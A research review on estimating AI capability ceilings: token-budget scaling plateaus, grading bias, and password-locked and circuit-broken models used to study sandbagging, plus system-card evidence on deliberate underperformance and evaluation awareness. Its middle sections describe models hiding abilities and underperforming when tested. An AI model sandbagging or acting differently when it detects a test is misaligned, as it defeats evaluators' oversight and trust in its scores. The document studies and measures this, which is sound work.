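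*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it covers. This doesn't strictly contradict AISI's finding, since a curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens may level off later. But the plateaus are a reason not to assume that the gains continue indefinitely.

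### Why curves go flat

A plateau may reflect a real limit on ability, but an evaluator should find out how the failed runs ended before accepting that explanation. McFadyen and colleagues' results with feedback imply that most failed runs ended without using up their budget.

| Benchmark | Failed runs that ended because the model repeated its answer | Failed runs that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|
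| SWE-Bench Pro | 99% | 1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 92% | 8% |
| FrontierMath | 86% | 14% |
| TerminalBench | 61% | 39% |

A failed run that stopped after 3 million tokens still counts as a failure when the budget is 30 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, the larger budget could hardly have helped, because almost no failed run used all of it. The plateau shows that the models stopped producing new answers under this prompt and stopping rule. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do if they kept working for 30 million tokens.

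A model that gives the same answer three times may have reached its limit, and the best test is to let it start again. The researchers compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%, which means many of the single runs had got stuck on questions the model could solve. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share rose only from 67% to 70%, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison probably favours the short runs, because a single run that stops early leaves most of its budget unused.

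Turn caps and timeouts have a similar effect. Some published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow an agent only 50 turns, and a larger token budget doesn't help once the agent has used them all. FrontierMath answers are programs, and in the June study the grader gave each one 30 seconds to run, so a correct but slow method failed no matter how many tokens the model had left. An evaluator can easily find these causes by recording which limit ended each run or made each answer fail.

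Poor context handling is harder to detect because the run looks normal. The model keeps working and using tokens, but it no longer has the information it needs. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores seemed to level off in the standard set-up for this reason. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same kind of summaries, so their results can't show how many failures occurred because a summary left out a detail. Rerunning some of the failed tasks with a different way of managing memory would help to estimate that number.

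A curve also goes flat when a test is too easy. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not raise its score. Just below 100%, percentage points can understate progress. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but cuts failures tenfold. For such cases, METR suggests using −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, which rises from 2 to 3 in this example.

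Bad grading can produce a plateau at any score. The June study used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade Humanity's Last Exam. When McFadyen and colleagues compared this grader with two stronger models on a sample of answers, they found it had rejected 22 of 184 correct ones (12%). Nearly all the disagreements came from three of the 20 questions in the sample. If a grader always rejects the right answer to a question, more compute cannot raise the score on that question. On HealthBench, the researchers could not tell whether the early plateau reflected missing medical knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or a grader that could no longer distinguish between good answers.

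A plateau can also come from the mix of tasks in a benchmark. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. If a benchmark has many ten-minute tasks, a few 20-hour tasks and nothing in between, scores could therefore rise with the token budget, stay level over a large range of budgets and then rise again. An evaluator who stopped raising the budget while scores were level would mistake the gap in task lengths for the model's limit.

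A plateau is more likely to reflect a real limit when the failed runs used their whole budget trying new approaches, the score is well below the maximum, the grader is reliable, and a different scaffold levels off at about the same score. Even then, the limit applies only to the procedures the evaluator tried.

### Two plateaus on one cyber range

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which evaluators test attacks. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

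In the June study, the oldest and the newest of the five models on this range both levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think they did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, seems to have reached a point it could not get past. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, though below the maximum. According to AISI, this version completed the whole range in six of ten attempts. A run that has finished all 32 steps cannot score higher, so only the incomplete runs can raise the average.

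The slope was close to zero for both models, so the slope alone does not show whether a model was stuck or had nearly exhausted the test. An evaluator also has to look at the height of the curve and at the individual runs. The sample of five runs of 32 steps was also so small that one more step in one run would have put the slope above the study's threshold. Both plateaus therefore mean that none of the five runs made progress between 50 million and 100 million tokens.

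An earlier test on the same range showed no plateau. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that models kept making progress as the budget rose to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. That test used an older version of Mythos Preview, which completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the range in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. The older version of Mythos Preview had more steps left to complete, which may be why it was still improving at a budget where the newer version had levelled off.

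AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Because the two Astra models always succeed, this range too can now give only a lower limit on their ability.

### How a curve can overstate ability

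A rising curve normally gives a lower limit on the ceiling, but only if the allowed effort includes everything the evaluator did. Feedback is the most obvious problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points over the first answer when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and by nine points when it did not. Anyone who could give such feedback would already know the answer. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions because a model could have tried each option in turn. Feedback is more realistic for software, where a programmer can often run tests, and for capture-the-flag tasks, where the model either finds the hidden text or does not.

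The curves without feedback also include some help that a user would not have, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model then moved on to a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer tended to keep it, so counting only the last answer did not lower the score.

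A model might overcome this by choosing among its own answers. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. But *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) finds that the gap between pass@*N* and the score one recent self-checking method achieves grows with the number of answers, *N*. The paper separates random errors in the model's judgements from systematic ones. Random errors generally shrink with more compute, because the model can compare the same answers repeatedly and average the results, while systematic errors seem to level off. For example, a model that prefers a neat but wrong proof to a clumsy correct one will usually make the same choice each time it compares them.

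Noise in the grading can also raise a score when only the best answer counts. On HealthBench, splitting the budget into ten runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, where success meant a score of at least 0.38 out of 1. The differences between GPT-4o-mini's grades and those of the stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. This is true of an average, but not when only the best of ten scores counts. With errors of this size, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass about 37% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the errors cluster on particular questions, but grading noise probably explains part of the 28-point gain.

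The same thing happens when an evaluator tests several models or scaffolds and keeps the best result. If the evaluator tries more scaffolds at large budgets than at small ones, a curve drawn through the best scores can rise even when extra tokens have no effect. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) examine this bias while studying how well people could do by sending each question to the most suitable model. They collected ten answers to each question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The naive method finds the model with the best record on each question and averages those records.

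Luck makes the result too high, as it does when reporting the best of 20 prompts. If each of the 21 models had a 50% chance of answering a certain question correctly, the most successful would get about 7.9 of its ten answers right on average, so the naive method would give about 79% instead of 50%.

Fowler and colleagues correct for this by calculating the naive score with different numbers of answers per model, *G*. As *G* grows, luck matters less and the score falls towards its true value. In the simplest version of the correction, they fit

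naive score = α + β*G*^(−λ),

where β and λ describe how large the bias is and how quickly it shrinks. The second term disappears as *G* grows, so α is the corrected score. In their simulations, this formula fitted well only with about 50 or more answers per model. They had ten, so they used a more flexible curve and checked it against simulated data and a separate statistical model.

The naive method overstated accuracy by only 1.2% on average and by 8.7% at most. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the correction lowered the score from 53.6% to 49.1%. The bias is much smaller than in the invented example because most models answer a given question correctly either almost always or almost never, so luck has little effect.

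Fowler and colleagues' headline result, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, needs more caution. The 82% is a reduction in errors compared with the best single model, and it assumes that a perfect, free judge can pick the correct answer from ten attempts by each of the 21 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this method scores 100% even with one answer per model. But GPQA questions have four options, so 21 random guesses would include the right one 99.8% of the time.

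## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known in advance

When an evaluator raises a model's score from 40% to 56%, nobody can check whether 56% is close to the model's full ability, because that ability is unknown. Researchers have therefore built models whose full ability they know. They take a model that has a skill, train it to hide the skill, and keep a key that restores it. They then try to recover the skill without the key and compare the result with the model's score when the key is used.

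Researchers usually hide the ability behind a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models on a strong model's answers to prompts that contained the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts that did not. The trained model performs well when it sees the password and imitates the weaker model otherwise. Its score with the password is the known ceiling, its score without the password is the plain score, and an elicitation method should close the gap between them.

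### How much fine-tuning recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues locked 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek and Mistral models, mostly by training them to imitate a model with about 1 billion parameters. The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers used separate problems to lock the models, unlock them and run the final test.

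On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a whole written solution is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise.

When the locked models learned to explain mistakes by imitating reference explanations, their scores levelled off well below what they could reach with the password. An evaluator without the password might have taken this for the limit of their ability. When the researchers used the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations instead, the scores came very close to those with the password. The earlier scores were probably lower because the locked models could not imitate the reference explanations well.

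Poor demonstrations caused a similar shortfall. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their full ability, and adding more of these demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The problem is worse when a model's ability exceeds that of every available demonstrator, because nobody can supply good examples.

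Recovery often spread beyond the demonstrated problems. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, restored performance on the rest. When the researchers locked a model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also helped with the other, even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were less secure to begin with. On MMLU, how far recovery spread varied by subject, and demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set did not work very well. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless biology questions may therefore not recover an ability it hides on dangerous ones.

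If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can grade answers, the evaluator can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. They repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and at explaining mistakes, but did worse on mathematics, where the model that the locked model imitated was rarely right.

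Selection depends on how often the locked model is right. If it gets 10% of its answers right, 640 attempts give about 64 correct ones, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, only about six are correct, so the other 58 answers in the training set are wrong. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random tokens.

### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to make the hidden ability harder to elicit by applying circuit breaking to password-locked models. This technique trains the model's internal activity, not just its answers, to differ when the password is absent.

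*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several elicitation methods on these models, two with the ordinary lock and two with the harder one. In prefilling, the evaluator starts the model's reply with words that commit it to answering correctly. Five-example prompting puts five solved questions in the prompt. Noise injection adds small random numbers to all the weights, in the hope of disrupting the habit of underperforming before the ability itself. GraphLearned is the paper's own method. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without the password.

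| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| GraphLearned | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

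No method worked best on all four models. Circuit breaking made the base model much harder to unlock with examples in the prompt, but prefilling still worked. On the instruct model, which was further trained to follow instructions, neither prompting method scored above 29%. These are raw scores, not the share of the hidden ability that each method recovered.

Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the ordinary locks. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) treats it as established that supervised fine-tuning brings out hidden ability when the evaluator has the weights. The number of demonstrations may explain the poor result. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning on four examples would have missed most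 of the ability that five examples in the prompt revealed.

### Acting on attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues' new method starts with attention heads, the network components that pass information between positions in the text. The researchers gave each of four models the same 400 MMLU questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with a prompt that included an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded the output of every head just before the answer, linked the quarter of all head pairs whose outputs varied together most closely, and sorted the heads into groups.

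In all four models, and with all four ways of forming groups, heads had fewer links within their own groups when the model underperformed. The average head lost links to between 0.31% and 1.66% of the other heads. Rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points in either direction, so different wording alone does not explain the drop.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. On MMLU, the score of the underperforming Mistral-24B rose from 24% to 53%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of random heads barely changed either score. Across the four models, scores under the honest prompt fell by no more than 1.25 points, which suggests that the method removed the underperformance without damaging much else. However, the 29-point gain for Mistral may be an overestimate, because on a much larger set of 13,228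 questions the gain was 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured the links between heads.

GraphLearned trains a small adjustment to the selected heads instead of leaving them switched off. With four demonstrations, it brought the four models to between 64% and 77% on MMLU. Its average scores were usually only a few points above those of ordinary fine-tuning, but its scores varied much less between trials, which would help an evaluator who can run only one or two. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation over five trials was 1.3 points, compared with 19.3 for fine-tuning all the weights.

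The method compares a condition in which the model answers honestly with one in which it does not. If an instruction caused the underperformance, another instruction can produce the honest condition. For the password-locked models, the researchers used prefilled replies instead of the password, because an evaluator would not have it. If a real model were sandbagging for unknown reasons, an evaluator would have to find a similar way to get honest answers without knowing whether it worked.

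### From a planted gap to an unknown one

Since the builders know the size of a planted gap, they can calculate the share that a method recovers:

*r* = (elicited score − plain score) / (score with the password − plain score).

Suppose a locked model scores 30% without the password and 80% with it, and a method raises the score without the password to 70%. The method has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, so *r* is 80%. The evaluator then applies the method to an ordinary model, whose score rises from 40% to 56%. If the method again recovers 80% of the hidden points, the full gap is 16/0.8 = 20 points, and the estimated ceiling is 60%.

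One locked model is too few for this. If *r* varied between 50% and 95% across locked models, the same 16-point gain would imply a ceiling anywhere from about 57% to 72%. The average can also mislead, because a method that recovers everything from four locked models and nothing from a fifth also averages 80%. A gain of 16 points would then suggest that the method had worked completely and needed no correction. No gain would be worrying, because the new model might resemble the fifth.

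When the method finds no hidden ability, the formula doesn't help, because zero divided by 0.8 is still zero. A model whose score does not change may have no hidden ability, or it may have one that the method can't uncover. A theorem discussed later limits what behaviour alone can prove about this.

Niyigaba and colleagues' results show that a correction measured on one model can fail badly on another, even when both have the same base. Suppose an evaluator tested five-example prompting on the password-locked base model, where it reached 57.8%, and found that it recovered 90% of the planted gap. The same prompting reached 26.8% on the circuit-broken base model. The correction would put that model's ceiling at 30% at most, but prefilling raised its score to 60.8%.

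The tasks and the demonstrations have to match as well. A recovery rate measured on writing programs is a poor guide to the rate for multiple-choice questions, which needed far more examples. If the rate was measured with excellent demonstrations but the ability being estimated has only mediocre ones, the rate will be too high and the corrected ceiling too low. Part of the new model's 16-point gain may also come from skill that fine-tuning taught it, and dividing that part by 0.8 would make the ceiling too high. Fine-tuning a model known to lack the skill would give some idea of how much the method teaches.

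Even a perfect correction would recover only the ability that the password hides. Greenblatt and colleagues built their models to test whether a method finds abilities that some prompt could bring out. The estimated ceiling of 60% still applies only to the evaluator's original scaffold and budget.

### Whether planted concealment is too easy to undo

The main objection to these tests is that researchers usually add the lock in a short final stage of training. Earlier work suggested that such training makes only shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. A model that learned to underperform during its main training, or that worked out for itself when a low score would be useful, might be much harder to unlock.

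Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection with small, 18-million-parameter models that had to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. They added the password lock to some models after their initial training and trained others with it from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. This supports the objection, but four times a handful of demonstrations is still a small amount of data. The experiment doesn't show whether the factor would be similar in a large language model, or in a model whose underperformance was not a simple response to a password.

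Planted locks are likely to be easier to remove than natural ones for other reasons too. Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained the strong behaviour into their models, which may have made it easier to bring out than a natural hidden ability would be. The weak answers were also attempts to imitate the strong ones, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on, whereas a real model might produce none. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers. This should not have revealed any hidden ability, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which suggests that almost any further training can weaken such a lock a little.

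They add that they did not model a developer who deliberately tries to defeat fine-tuning, and that their models are a poor test of prompting methods because they made no effort to make the models resist prompting. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that one correct demonstration restored the full performance of their sandbagging models. They warn, however, that it may be easier to elicit hidden ability from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals, and that a few models built from a single base can't support estimates of general rates.

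The objection is a bigger problem for the calibration than for the tests themselves. If planted locks are easier to undo than real concealment, *r* will be too high and the corrected ceiling too low, by an unknown amount. But the tests can still expose weak methods. All four locked models in the table stayed below 16% under noise injection, so if noise fails to improve a new model, that is very little evidence that the model has no hidden ability. The objection also applies less to ordinary obstacles such as a bad answer format, which nobody designed to resist removal and which may be easier to overcome than a planted lock.

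### Sandbagging in frontier models

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the most capable models sandbag. The best public evidence is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These reports show that models can underperform when asked to, but contain little evidence that models do so unprompted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also lowered its score on this test, but on an internal programming benchmark it did not underperform even when told to. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Because these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring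 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), they are evidence of an ability rather than a tendency to use it.

Refusals are much easier to allow for than deliberately wrong answers, because an evaluator can see them. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, and 90.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI's warning level, the experts' score of 80%, lies between the two scores. OpenAI can treat 90.0% as a cautious upper estimate as far as refusals are concerned. It has no such adjustment for deliberately wrong answers, which look the same as honest mistakes.

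Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a direct search for sandbagging, which Anthropic calls lightweight. Anthropic took 500 random transcripts from automated chemical and biological tests of a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards, and 300 from cybersecurity tests. Another model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

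If the grader detected every case of sandbagging, finding none in 800 transcripts would make a rate above about 0.4% unlikely. If it detected only one case in ten, the rate could still be nearly 4%. Anthropic could estimate how often the grader detects sandbagging by mixing in transcripts from a model it had told to underperform, although a grader that detects instructed sandbagging might still miss sandbagging that occurs without instruction.

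A model that sandbags only on tests must first recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a result from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit examined the model's conduct, not its abilities, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying so little about how this awareness changes what the model does. To look for an effect on capability tests, an evaluator could give the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the scores.

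## Methods for extending a trend beyond the measured range

An evaluator who has removed every obstacle they know of still has only the scores they measured. To estimate how much higher the model could score, they have to find a trend in those scores and extend it. The word "trend" has several meanings, and not all of these kinds of trend help estimate the highest score a particular model could reach.

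### Which trend to extend

A compute trend follows one model as it gets more attempts or more tokens. A method trend follows one model as people invent better prompts, tools and scaffolds for it. A release trend follows successive models in a fixed set-up. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) uses a grid with newer models further to the right and newer methods further down. A method trend runs down this grid and a release trend runs across it. Most published records move in both directions at once, because developers test each new model with the latest methods.

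Only compute trends and method trends can be used to estimate a particular model's ceiling, because every score in them comes from the same weights. If a developer's last four models scored 20, 30, 40 and 50, the release trend suggests a score of 60 for the next model, but not how well the fourth would do with better tools. Release trends also depend on outside circumstances. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that METR's time horizons have grown along with computing power since 2019, so their growth may slow if growth in computing power does. A chip shortage could therefore flatten the trend without changing what any existing model can do.

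A method trend would be the most useful guide for someone worried about stolen weights, but there is little data. Scher explains that developers move to a new base model in a little under a year and replace their flagship versions every few months, so nobody has much reason to keep improving the set-up for an old model. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%, then 38.3%, then 95.35% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games as its set-up improved. This series is hard to extend because improvements to a set-up have no natural unit. The first improvement was a change to two settings and the second was a new scaffold, so it is unclear what a third step of the same size would be. Forecasters usually plot such gains against the date instead, which assumes that people will keep inventing useful methods at the same rate.

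### What each curve implies at the limit

An evaluator can fit a curve to a compute trend because compute has a unit, such as tokens or attempts. In the common curves below, *n* is the amount of compute, *S* is the score, and the other letters are positive numbers that the evaluator estimates from the data.

| Shape | Formula | How it behaves | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential levelling-off | *S* = *L* − *a*e^(−*cn*) | Each extra million tokens removes the same share of the remaining shortfall | *L* |
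| Power law | *S* = *L* − *an*^(−*b*) | Each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining shortfall | *L* |
| Straight line in the logarithm | *S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n* | Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points | None |

A straight-line trend in scores must eventually bend because no score can exceed 100%, but the line's formula does not show where. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that the best-fitting curve depends on how the model uses the extra compute. Results from repeated attempts with a checker often fit a variant of the power law. Elo ratings, which rank players by their wins and losses against each other, do not keep rising as compute increases, even though the scale has no upper limit.

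Suppose a model scores 30% with 1 million tokens per task, 40% with 10 million and 45% with 100 million. The gains are 10 points and then 5. They might keep halving, or follow the series 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, which starts the same way. The table continues both series and adds the straight line that best fits the three scores.

| Tokens per task | Each gain is half the last | Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, … | Straight line |
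|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| 10 million | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.3 |
| 100 million | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| 1 billion | 47.5 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| 10 billion | 48.8 | 50.8 | 60.8 |
| 100 billion | 49.4 | 52.8 | 68.3 |

If the gains keep halving, the limit is 50%. The shortfall from that limit follows a power law, starting at 20 points at 1 million tokens and halving with every tenfold increase in tokens. The second series passes 50% after two more tenfold steps and never levels off, but it grows so slowly that it needs 11 tenfold steps from the first budget to reach 60%.

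At 1 billion tokens, the first two curves differ by only 0.8 points. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the evaluator could not tell the curves apart. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 points would take about 16,000 tasks. Even the straight line misses the measured scores by less than two points, but extending it gives very different estimates of the model's performance with more tokens.

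Running the same tasks at every budget helps, because a hard task lowers all the scores together. But the last gain still comes from only five tasks. If the model had solved two more tasks at 100 million tokens, the gains would be 10 and 7. If each later gain were also 0.7 times the one before it, the limit would be 30 + 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 63%. If the model had solved two fewer, the limit would be about 44%.

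A close fit to three scores is little evidence for a power law with a limit, because that curve has three unknown numbers and will pass exactly through almost any three scores with shrinking gains. The evaluator needs at least one more score, ideally at a much larger budget, to see which curve predicts it. At 10 billion tokens per task, the straight line is 12 points above the halving curve, a difference the evaluator could probably detect with 100 tasks. Running those tasks could use up to a trillion tokens.

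### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

The best-studied compute trend is the rise in success with repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

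Many of these curves roughly fit

coverage = exp(−*ak*^(−*b*)),

where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are positive. As *k* grows, the exponent approaches zero and coverage approaches 100%. The formula therefore assumes the ceiling instead of estimating it, and some of the results show how this can go wrong. Every model in the Pythia family still had zero coverage on the programming problems after 10,000 attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% because the answer key was wrong for one problem.

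The ceiling also depends on having a way to recognise correct answers. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on harder mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer without the answer key rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The power law is puzzling because if a model solves a task with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of failing *k* times is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially and thus much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that failure rates on individual tasks do fall exponentially. They attribute the slower fall of the average to differences between tasks.

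The explanation is easiest to follow when the success chances have a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is

*f*(*p*) = *p*^(α−1) (1 − *p*)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β set the shape and B(α, β) is the number that makes the total probability 1. A small α means that many tasks have a success chance close to zero. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) from 0 to 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)^*k* only replaces β with β + *k* in the exponent, so the integral is

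average failure = B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *k*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *k*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When *k* is large, Γ(β + *k*)/Γ(α + β + *k*) is close to *k*^(−α). Therefore

average failure ≈ *Ck*^(−α), with *C* = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

When α and β are both 1, every success chance is equally common and the average failure rate after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. If every task instead had a success chance of one half, the failure rate after 100 attempts would be less than one in 10^30.

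After *k* attempts at each task, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those the model has a chance of about 1/*k* or less of solving on a single attempt. The share of such tasks shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−α). If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts will halve the average failure rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, average failure follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of success chances *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). This also explains why attempts to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests succeeded faster than a power law predicts. All 159 requests worked within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of nearly impossible requests remained to slow the decline in average failure.

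A beta distribution gives no task a success chance of exactly zero, so it too implies a ceiling of 100%. If a share *z* of the tasks is impossible for the model, coverage will level off at 1 − *z* instead. This share is hard to measure with repeated attempts, because even ten thousand failures in a row on a task show only that the success chance is probably below 0.03%. Up to 10,000 attempts, the coverage curve would look almost the same whether 10% of the tasks were impossible or the model solved those tasks once in a million attempts.

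### Predicting many attempts from a few

Even when evaluators cannot determine a system's maximum score, they may want to predict its score with 1,000 attempts after running only ten. The common method is to plot success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even when the data contain no noise, because a power law may appear only after many attempts.

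For example, suppose the failure rate after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.1. It falls from 100% with one attempt to 17% with ten, mostly because the first term shrinks. A straight line through these two points on a log-log plot predicts a failure rate of about 0.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true rate is 5.1%, because by then nearly all of it comes from the second term, which shrinks slowly.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also give hard problems a larger share of the attempts by always choosing the problem with the fewest successes so far. They checked their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts against 10,000 real attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their method was the most accurate. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier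 method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated the rates.

The method requires attempts to be independent, with a fixed chance of success above zero. It therefore does not apply to agents that learn from their failed attempts, as many now do. Under these requirements the fitted curve always approaches 100%, so the method can predict the score at a given number of attempts but cannot find a ceiling.

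### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across many different prompts rather than repeated uses of one prompt. From tests of only 1,000 prompts, for example, they estimate how effective the best of 100,000 will be. They aim to predict harmful outputs before a model's release, but an evaluator has much the same problem when estimating how far a long search for prompts could raise a score.

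One method measures the probability *p* that the model produces a given behaviour in response to each prompt in a sample. It converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keeps the ten highest. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggest that these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits this line and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

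Suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in a million attempts (10^−6) and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best of 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. The extended trend always approaches a probability of 1, so this method also can't reveal a limit below 1.

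Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger held-out sets. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

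| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success chance of the best prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set success chance | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

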